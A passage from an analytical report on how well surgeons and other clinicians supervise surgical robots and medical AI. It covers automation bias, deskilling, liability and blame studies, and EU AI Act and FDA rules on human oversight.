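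The 60.6% also includes any surgeon who would have cut in the same wrong place without help, so it isn't a pure measure of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, measures it more strictly, counting only cases where a person first judges correctly and then changes to the machine's wrong answer.

### Discrimination and suspicion

A supervisor can miss errors because they can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or because they accept suggestions too readily. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each overlay seems wrong to the surgeon to some degree, and that the surgeon rejects any overlay that seems wrong enough to exceed a personal threshold. Incorrect overlays seem more wrong on average, but some correct overlays seem more wrong than some incorrect ones.

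*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct overlays, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of wrong overlays rejected) − z(share of correct overlays rejected)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Morais's surgeons rejected 39.4% of wrong overlays and 23.1% of correct ones, so their d′ was −0.27 − (−0.74) = 0.47, which is weak discrimination. If half the overlays were wrong, someone with that d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting them would judge about 59% correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

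The surgeons were also biased towards accepting the overlays, but correcting this would not help much. With a d′ of 0.47, if they lowered their threshold for rejecting until they caught 80% of the wrong overlays, they would also reject about 65% of the correct ones. Telling surgeons to be more suspicious therefore mostly produces more rejections. Catching 90% of errors while rejecting only 10% of good suggestions would take a d′ of about 2.6, which better information might achieve but a warning about automation bias can't.

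The 0.47 comes from pooling all the surgeons' answers. If their thresholds differed widely, pooling would make discrimination look worse than it was for a typical surgeon.

### Wrong advice in other specialties

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did even worse in one respect. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer and saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

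| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got most of these mammograms wrong. This study also used a fake AI, which was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A real product would make fewer errors, giving readers more reason to trust it, and that could make each error harder to catch.

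*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues wrote all the advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, so the problem may lie less with machines than with advice in general. If so, a colleague's confident mistake could mislead a surgeon just as a robot's could, and adding a second human to check the robot would not fully solve the problem.

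*Stuck on Suggestions* reports more encouraging results. AI improved the overall performance of 28 pathology experts, although it led them to change a correct judgement to a wrong one in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't comparable with Morais's 60.6%, because the two studies measure different things.

Overlays have had mixed results among surgeons. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* reports a benefit in tests such as choosing where to cut. But the researchers left out frames blurred by smoke or bleeding when they measured the AI's own accuracy, and surgeons most need reliable help in those conditions.

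*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch videos of real injuries with or without AI overlays. In one video, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the plausible range was from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Surgeons without an advanced skills certificate did better with the overlay. Certified surgeons recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with it and 84.6% without it, though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the overlay may distract experts from how they normally look at tissue.

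*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* is the only live test here, and it covers just six pituitary operations. The AI overlay caused no measurable distraction. The team's trust in it was moderate, with a median of 4.3 out of 7. They complained that it was inaccurate around the carotid arteries, which supply the brain and which the surgeon most needs to avoid.

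### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Bainbridge's claim about skill can be tested by letting people use a machine for a while, then taking it away and seeing how they do. The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates.

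The study couldn't rule out other causes, because it compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The heavier workload, rather than any loss of skill, may have led doctors to look less carefully.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

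| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors had a significantly higher detection rate in colonoscopies with AI. After the AI phase, their rate was higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies, so the trial showed no sign that they had learned from the AI or lost skill. Experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly in any phase.

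The Norwegian trial is the better test because it followed the same doctors through every phase, but it doesn't settle whether doctors lose skill after a few months with AI. For experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Both studies measured only how well doctors notice things on a screen. A surgeon who has stopped operating by hand has more skill to lose, and neither study measured that.

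Trainees risk never acquiring the skill. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a trainee who gets step-by-step prompts may complete a procedure successfully without understanding the anatomy or what to do if something fails. The paper proposes checking whether the trainee still performs well without the prompts.

### When a team beats its members

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This contradicts hospitals' usual justification for supervision, which is that the combination does better than either alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations did better than humans alone, but where the AI was better than the human, adding the human tended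 to make the results worse.

The rates from the surgeons' experiment show how this happens. Take the AI that gets 50 suggestions in 1,000 wrong, and suppose a surgeon choosing alone would get 100 wrong. The surgeon accepts 30 of the AI's errors and rejects 239 suggestions. If 10% of the surgeon's replacements are wrong, they add 24 errors, for a total of 54. The team does much better than the surgeon alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

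Later colonoscopy results show that doctors using AI can do better than doctors alone. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. The benefit was significant for experts but not for less experienced doctors. The Norwegian trial found the reverse with the same product. Neither trial tested the AI alone, which can't steer a colonoscope.

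Colonoscopy suits this kind of teamwork because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking closer. The check takes a few seconds, even when the mark is false, and may reveal a growth the doctor had missed. A surgeon can't check a suggested incision as easily before making it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research showing that automation bias increases when the machine's answer is harder to check.

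Even a system that only marks suspicious spots can make people less accurate. The same paper cites studies of older software for reading mammograms, in which wrong prompts caused readers to miss cancers they had spotted without help. In a population-scale study, readers' accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. On this scale, 1 means the reader always rates a cancer as more suspicious than healthy tissue, and 0.5 is guessing.

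### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support supervisors, but few have evidence from surgery. One is to have the supervisor record a judgement before seeing the machine's. This helps prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record of who was right. A surgeon could mark the incision line first, and the software could then show its own line only where the two differ. The protection may be only partial, since some of the pathologists abandoned correct judgements they had already made. Recording a judgement first also takes time, so it makes most sense for plans and irreversible steps, such as cutting a duct. Users may also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance.

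Asking questions is a milder form of the same idea. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) favour "reflection machines", which prompt people to think about their decisions, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt the machine's answer. They favour these partly because they think operators have a moral duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high. That argument would hold even if the prompts didn't reduce errors.

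Hospitals could measure supervision directly by planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planting errors during an operation would be reckless, so hospitals would have to test surgeons on recordings or in a simulator, where they may be more alert than usual. Estimating one surgeon's catch rate precisely would also take many planted errors. A surgeon who catches 8 of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 64%.

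Displays of uncertainty should help a supervisor know where to look. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends that overlays distinguish structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred, and avoid any green light that seems to authorise a cut. Surgeons should also be able to hide the overlay. But these displays can't reveal errors the machine makes with confidence, and signalling uncertainty can also mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld its uncertain answers from clinicians. This reduced the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. They may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

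A separate automatic monitor doesn't get tired. Thompson and colleagues' meat-pulling robot caught 19 of its 21 failures by monitoring disagreement among its own models. In a comment accompanying *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University calls for models of each patient's body that keep the robot within protective boundaries. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors and the surgeon catches 39% of the rest. Together they miss about 12%, compared with 61% for the surgeon alone. This optimistically assumes that the surgeon is no worse at catching the errors the monitor misses, and stays just as alert knowing that the monitor is there.

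The monitor also has to be good at checking, and people can easily mistake sounding like a surgeon for that skill. In a study described in STITCHES, targeted prompts made an AI's narration of gallbladder operations more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

Regular practice without the machine could help prevent skill loss, but it can harm patients. If the Danish figures are right, a doctor who does 100 colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice will miss adenomas that AI would have helped to find in about 12 patients. Practice on simulators avoids this harm. Ophthalmology Times reports a proposal for mandatory simulator sessions that recreate AI failures, as in aviation, and for trainees to learn to reason independently before they use AI. These sessions would also address Bainbridge's point about rare cases, because a simulator can show a surgeon more failures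 in an afternoon than they would otherwise see in years.

### When less intervention is safer

Whether better supervision helps depends on how accurate the machine already is. European law assumes that it does help, since it expects the overseers of high-risk AI to be able to guard against automation bias. The table extends the earlier example to machines that make more or fewer errors. It compares three arrangements: nobody intervenes, a surgeon supervises with the same accuracy as those in the experiment, or a much better supervisor catches 90% of errors and rejects only 10% of correct suggestions. When either supervisor replaces a suggestion, the replacement is wrong 10% of the time.

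| Machine's errors per 1,000 suggestions | Errors if nobody intervenes | Errors with a supervisor like Morais's surgeons | Errors with a much better supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 148 | 46 |
| 50 | 50 | 54 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 12 |

The case for improving supervision is strong in the first two rows, where a better supervisor removes most of the errors of a poor or middling machine and an ordinary one removes few or none. In the last row, even the excellent supervisor slightly increases the number of errors, because most of what they reject was right. Similarly, in Dietvorst's experiments, forecasters who could adjust the model as much as they liked were less accurate than those who could not adjust it at all.

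Every error counts as equally harmful in these figures, but a supervisor who catches only the fatal ones could be worth having despite many needless corrections. The figures also leave out that surgeons can disagree with a good suggestion and make an equally good cut somewhere else. On the other hand, the table may overstate the benefit of supervision, because it is based on supervisors staying just as alert when the machine almost never fails, which Mackworth's results make unlikely.

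The table also describes a supervisor who replaces the machine's choice with another. A supervisor who only pauses the robot does less damage when wrong, as long as the robot can wait safely. This suggests letting people freely stop a reliable robot but making it harder for them to change what it does, unless they have information the robot lacks, such as that the patient is bleeding outside the camera's view.

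Some decisions must be made too quickly for a supervisor to approve them. An implanted defibrillator has to shock a failing heart within seconds, and patients would die if a doctor had to approve each shock. A surgical robot's automatic stop near an artery is similar. In both cases engineers can test the decision thoroughly beforehand, and waiting for a person is more dangerous than an occasional mistake.

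Soft-tissue surgery hasn't reached that point. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. But SRT-H did only part of the operation, outside the body, and its failure rate could still be as high as 31%. That would be worse than the failure rate in the top row of the table, where even a mediocre supervisor is better than none.

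## Who answers for harm, and what the rules require of the supervisor

Surgeons who supervise a robot may have to answer for errors that most of their colleagues would also have missed. The likelihood depends partly on whom ordinary people blame, since they sit on juries in some countries, and partly on what regulators expect a supervisor to do.

### Whom the public blames

In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) asked people who is most responsible when robotic surgery harms a patient. Their iRobotSurgeon survey ran throughout 2020 and collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. The researchers found some respondents through collaborators' social networks and paid others a dollar each on Mechanical Turk. Everyone read five invented cases and chose the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party.

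1. A surgeon operates by teleoperation on a patient in another country and cuts a major blood vessel. A support surgeon in the room stops the bleeding, but the patient has already lost too much blood to escape harm.
2. A robotic telescope malfunctions and gives the surgeon the wrong location for a blood vessel, which the surgeon then cuts.
3. A surgeon programs a robot to put screws into a patient's spine and supervises while it works. The robot misplaces a screw, and the patient wakes up unable to move their legs. An investigation finds that the surgeon programmed the robot correctly.
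4. A surgeon recommends a hip replacement. A robot performs it independently while the surgeon supervises and doesn't intervene. The operation goes as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse.
5. A robot develops a new operation for pancreatic cancer, which does better than existing treatments in clinical trials. A surgeon refers a patient for it. The robot can't manage a complication, and the patient is harmed.

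The table shows how respondents divided the blame. Jamjoom and colleagues report the largest shares, and the others can be calculated from their totals and test statistics.

| Case | Surgeon | Manufacturer | Hospital | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Teleoperation | 67.6% (and 9.5% for the support surgeon) | 7.7% | 11.2% | 3.9% |
| 2. Faulty telescope | 20.8% | 69.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 3. Misplaced screw | 24.2% | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
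| 4. Painful hip | 45.6% | 13.7% | 19.2% | 21.5% |
| 5. Robot's own technique | 33.4% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots make more of the decisions, but only up to a point, and that people disagree about whom to blame when the robot is fully autonomous. The disagreement is clear, but the trend is less convincing because the cases differ in the cause of the harm as well as in the robot's autonomy. The surgeon is equally in control in the first two cases, yet the share of respondents blaming the surgeon falls from 68% in the first to 21% in the second, where a device malfunctions. Respondents seem to have blamed whoever was responsible for what went wrong.

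Nothing malfunctions in the hip case, but nearly half of respondents blamed the surgeon, perhaps for recommending the operation. More than a fifth chose "other", and some of them probably meant that nobody was to blame. In 308 of the 811 "other" answers across all five cases, respondents commented that nobody was to blame. In another 166 comments, they held one or more parties responsible, which suggests that some people wanted to divide the blame but had to pick one party.

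A third of respondents blamed the surgeon in the last case. Jamjoom and colleagues say the robot makes all the decisions in this case, but the surgeon decided to refer the patient. Although the trials make that decision easy to defend, someone could still hold the surgeon responsible for it. So this case doesn't quite show that people blame surgeons who had no part in what happened.

The respondents weren't a representative sample of any country. People who worked in health care were slightly more likely to blame the surgeon and slightly less likely to blame the manufacturer. Age, gender, education, profession and previous surgery together explain less than 2% of the variation in how much people blamed surgeons.

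### The moral crumple zone

Jamjoom and colleagues see some support in their results for the idea of a *moral crumple zone*, a term the researcher Madeleine Elish coined. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system of people and machines fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for something they barely controlled, protecting the technology's reputation.

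In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent about the automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but people are bad at supervising automation, and Uber should have known this.

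Jamjoom and colleagues cite supporting evidence from an experiment by Awad and colleagues. When a person and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the human driver more. American law can have a similar effect in medicine through the *learned intermediary* doctrine, under which a manufacturer that has adequately warned the doctor about a product's risks is less exposed to claims from the patient. A warning that the surgeon must watch the robot at all times could therefore help protect the manufacturer, even if nobody can watch that closely for three hours.

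But the nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the survey's clearest example of supervised autonomy, the misplaced screw, only 24% blamed the supervising surgeon. After the 2014 collision between a driverless truck and a water cart, Western Australia's regulator blamed the mine's procedures, although a control room operator had given the truck its instructions. In both cases an investigation had explained what happened. A surgeon is in a weaker position if the robot's records are incomplete or only the manufacturer can read them, so whether the surgeon becomes a crumple zone may depend a lot on who has the evidence.

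Some clinicians expect to be blamed. In the interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a doctor trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, the doctor would still be at fault, because the doctor was supposed to oversee the machine. Three of the 20 professionals in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. One of them, a GP, would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its mistakes.

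### Is it fair to hold the supervisor responsible?

The complaint that supervisors are treated unfairly rests on the principle that people should answer only for harm they could have prevented. In the earlier example of an instrument that reaches an artery before the surgeon can react, punishing the surgeon would be unfair and wouldn't help the next patient, since no amount of care would make the surgeon fast enough.

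However, the surgeon made other decisions that day without time pressure. They chose to use the robot on this patient, checked the registration and approved the plan. They may also have decided how fast the robot could move near an artery. It is fair to hold the surgeon responsible for these decisions, even if the final movement was beyond their control.

Supporters of naming a responsible person can reply that patients need one. If nobody is clearly responsible, the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer can all blame each other, and an injured patient may have to pursue all three to find out what happened. A surgeon who expects to answer for the result also has good reason to refuse a robot they don't trust. Patients seem to want this protection. Participants in the Danish choice experiment gave more weight to a responsible physician than to anything else.

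I find this reply persuasive as long as the surgeon has real power to refuse. If a hospital has bought an expensive robot and expects its surgeons to use it, holding the surgeon responsible gives the patient someone to complain to, but a manager may have been the one who could have prevented the injury. The reply also supports less than it first seems to, because answering for harm involves several duties that can fall on different people. The surgeon can explain to the patient what happened while the manufacturer or an insurer pays, and punishment can depend on whether anyone was careless.

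The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient who sues the manufacturer has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Another way to divide responsibility is by how the doctor used the machine. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* cites the view of Abràmoff and colleagues that the developer should be at fault if the clinician used the software properly and carefully, while the clinician should be at fault if the software was only assisting. This rule works well for a program that makes a diagnosis by itself or one that only offers a second opinion. It is much harder to apply to a robot like STAR, which planned its own stitches but fired the needle only when the operator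 approved. Both would have had a part in placing a stitch that leaked.

### What mock jurors punish

Researchers have tested how potential jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI. The experiments didn't cover surgeons, but a radiologist, like a supervisor, must decide whether to trust the machine.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that gave more than 1,300 members of the public two cases in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing an abnormality. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the abnormality was in the chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions, one of which didn't mention AI.

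AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. They were less harsh when they also learned the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because a warning from a machine that often raises false alarms is weak evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of them but also flags 95 patients without one. About two thirds of its warnings are false. A juror who hears only that the AI was right in this case can't know that the radiologist had good reason to doubt its warning.

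Jurors also care about how the doctor reached the decision. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Some read that the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and others that the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result.

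Penn State reports that nearly 75% of participants in the first group thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% in the second. The study had 282 participants, and with about 140 in each group, the true gap could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were giving the radiologist credit for the procedure. This gives doctors a legal reason to record a judgement before they see the machine's, which may also protect them from anchoring on its answer. But a doctor could glance at the scan, write "normal" and get the same credit from a jury.

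Experiments in the United States suggest that fear of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice, since lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable when the doctors reject it. Many people expect such fear to have the opposite effect, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Their randomized trial, run in more than one country, studied whether rejecting AI advice also makes doctors more likely to be held liable where court-appointed experts decide liability.

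If jurors punish rejection more than acceptance, this could make automation bias worse. Let *a* be the chance that a court holds a surgeon liable for accepting a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, and *r* the chance that it does so for rejecting one that was right. If the surgeon thinks the suggestion has a probability *q* of being wrong, accepting it carries a legal risk of q × a, and rejecting it carries a risk of (1 − q) × r. A surgeon who thought only about lawsuits would therefore reject the suggestion when

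q > r ÷ (a + r)

If *a* and *r* are equal, the surgeon rejects any suggestion that is more likely wrong than right. If rejection is twice as risky, the threshold rises to 67%. A surgeon who is 60% sure that the robot is about to cut in the wrong place is then legally safer letting it continue. Most surgeons care about more than lawsuits, but the legal pressure works against the independent judgement that a supervisor is there to provide.

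The size of this pressure is uncertain. Participants in these studies read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Surgeons also don't always get clear advice to accept or reject. A jury might be more forgiving of a surgeon who stopped a robot because something looked wrong than of a radiologist who had time to look again.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

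Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or both.

The article lists five things that the system must enable a supervisor to do, each of which is harder in an operating theatre than it sounds.

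| What the supervisor must be able to do | Difficulty in surgery |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies | Attention fades during a long, uneventful operation, and a cut that is 2 mm too deep is hard to see |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may make surgeons more suspicious without making them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones |
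| Interpret the output correctly | A wrong suggestion can look as convincing as a right one |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Nobody can reverse a cut, and the surgeon may be out of practice |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The surgeon may have less than a second, and stopping with a needle in moving tissue may not be safe |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a maker may not have to meet all of them equally for every product. They also require makers only to enable oversight, so a robot could meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in its manual and a training module, even if its supervisors still accepted most of its mistakes, as surgeons did with the mock AI's wrong overlays.

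Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For a surgical robot, that would normally be the hospital. The requirement for authority matters for fairness, because a hospital would struggle to meet it if it made surgeons responsible for a robot but did not let them refuse to use it. But Article 14 also gives makers an opportunity to shift the burden to surgeons. A maker that can't control a risk technically may be tempted to specify that the surgeon should watch for it.

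A medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale and it either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Most surgical robots need such an assessment, but not all of them use AI in the Act's sense. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 14 might therefore not apply to a bone-milling robot that follows a fixed program, but it would apply to one that uses machine learning to adjust its path. Yet the surgeon's task of noticing when the cutter goes wrong is much the same with either robot.

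None of this applies to medical devices yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. They will apply to AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Robots already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, so hospitals could be using exempt robots well into the 2030s.

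In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules that would move medical devices to the part of the Act's annex for products exempt from most of its direct requirements. If the Parliament and the Council adopt this, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to surgical robots. The change would help device makers, who have complained of having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. But the existing device rules treat supervision mostly as a matter of usability and training, and they have no equivalent to Article 14's list. Patients would therefore lose some protection unless the Commission added similar requirements to the device rules, which it could do later.

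### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA has no equivalent of Article 14 for surgical robots. In September 2026 it published 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a surgical robot. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the draft's subjects, including the robot's stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training.

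Several of these affect whether a surgeon can supervise the robot. A long delay or a poor picture makes an error harder to catch, and training affects how the surgeon responds to it. The draft therefore covers more than whether a person is present. But it mostly applies to robots that need the least supervision in this sense, because the surgeon makes the movements.

According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the FDA's draft describes robotic surgical systems as teleoperated and controlled by software. It covers systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, although some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. "Remote" means that the surgeon's console is outside the operating room, so even a surgeon in the next room counts as remote. This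 definition is sensible because that surgeon can't see the patient or reach the table immediately.

The line between supervised and autonomous robots is less clear. Undated FDA slides define autonomous medical devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. A bone-milling robot fits that definition but also works under a surgeon's supervision, so it could fall inside or outside the draft's scope. Hospitals have used such robots for years, so the question applies to existing products as well as future ones.

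RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. Manufacturers can reasonably object to meeting two versions of the same requirement. Looser cybersecurity requirements would be harder to justify if they affected the controls a supervisor relies on, because an attacker who can move the instruments may also be able to disable the stop button. The questions about simulation also matter, because a simulator is the safest place to test whether surgeons notice a robot's mistakes.

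The FDA scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft leaves out. Medmarc reports that the topics include terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, health care providers, patients and the public to exchange ideas that can support the evaluation of benefits and risks. It doesn't propose any rules. (The FDA's website now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order, but the subject is the same.)

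The FDA's record suggests that rules could take a long time. The FDA (2015) prepared a discussion paper for an earlier workshop on surgical robots, which also didn't set policy, and its draft guidance came 11 years later. The agency may move faster now, since surgical robots are among its priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Meanwhile, manufacturers can apply to sell robots that the draft doesn't cover, and the FDA would have to judge each application without specific guidance on how a surgeon should supervise them.

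### Grading risk by independence and consequence

The FDA has set out some ideas on independence in a discussion paper about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It published the paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper isn't binding or even draft guidance.

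The paper grades risk on one scale for how independently the device acts and another for how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. On the first scale, a device that gives a patient a risk score for heart disease ranks below one that tells the patient to go to the emergency department. A device that prescribes medicine or starts a set of clinical orders by itself ranks higher still, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The second scale separates equally independent devices, such as a robot that aims a camera by itself and one that cuts by itself.

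These two scales would suit surgical robots well, but the paper as it stands would apply to few of them because it covers only devices that rely on generative AI. SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, has raised the broader problem that existing device classes were designed for tools with fixed functions and fit poorly when a surgical tool has sensors, software and some autonomy.

Supervision affects the first scale. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device under continuous clinician supervision would be treated differently from one that acts entirely by itself. This is reasonable if the clinician catches most errors. But if clinicians catch only 39%, as the surgeons did with the mock AI, a device could move into a lower risk category because of supervision that misses most of its errors. Regulators could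 avoid this by lowering the category only when the maker has measured how well supervision works.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether devices for patients are riskier than devices for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output. The agency asks a similar question about generalists and specialists. It also asks whether devices that carry out several steps by themselves need extra oversight, since people have fewer opportunities to review them. These questions address what a person can check, which is more useful than asking whether a person is present.

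The FDA also proposes testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. A maker would first measure the device's knowledge, communication and safety against benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. One option is *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs alongside a hospital's normal routine without affecting patients. This is a safe way to count the device's mistakes, but it can't show whether a supervisor would catch them, because nobody acts on its output.

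The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring after sale. That trade might be good for a tool that drafts notes, which a doctor can correct, but it is much worse for a robot that cuts, because the monitoring would start only once the robot was operating on patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to refine them. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. Its members have an interest in this, because clinician oversight can reassure patients and also leave clinicians with more of the responsibility.

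### Presence and performance

The rules differ in how far they test the supervisor, as opposed to the machine or the controls.

| Rule | Requirement for the machine | Requirement for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can oversee | The means to understand, override and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | None | Competence, training, authority and support |
| FDA draft guidance | Evidence on delay, motion, vision, software and more | Direct control or supervision by a qualified practitioner |
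| FDA discussion paper | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation | None yet; supervision may lower the risk category |
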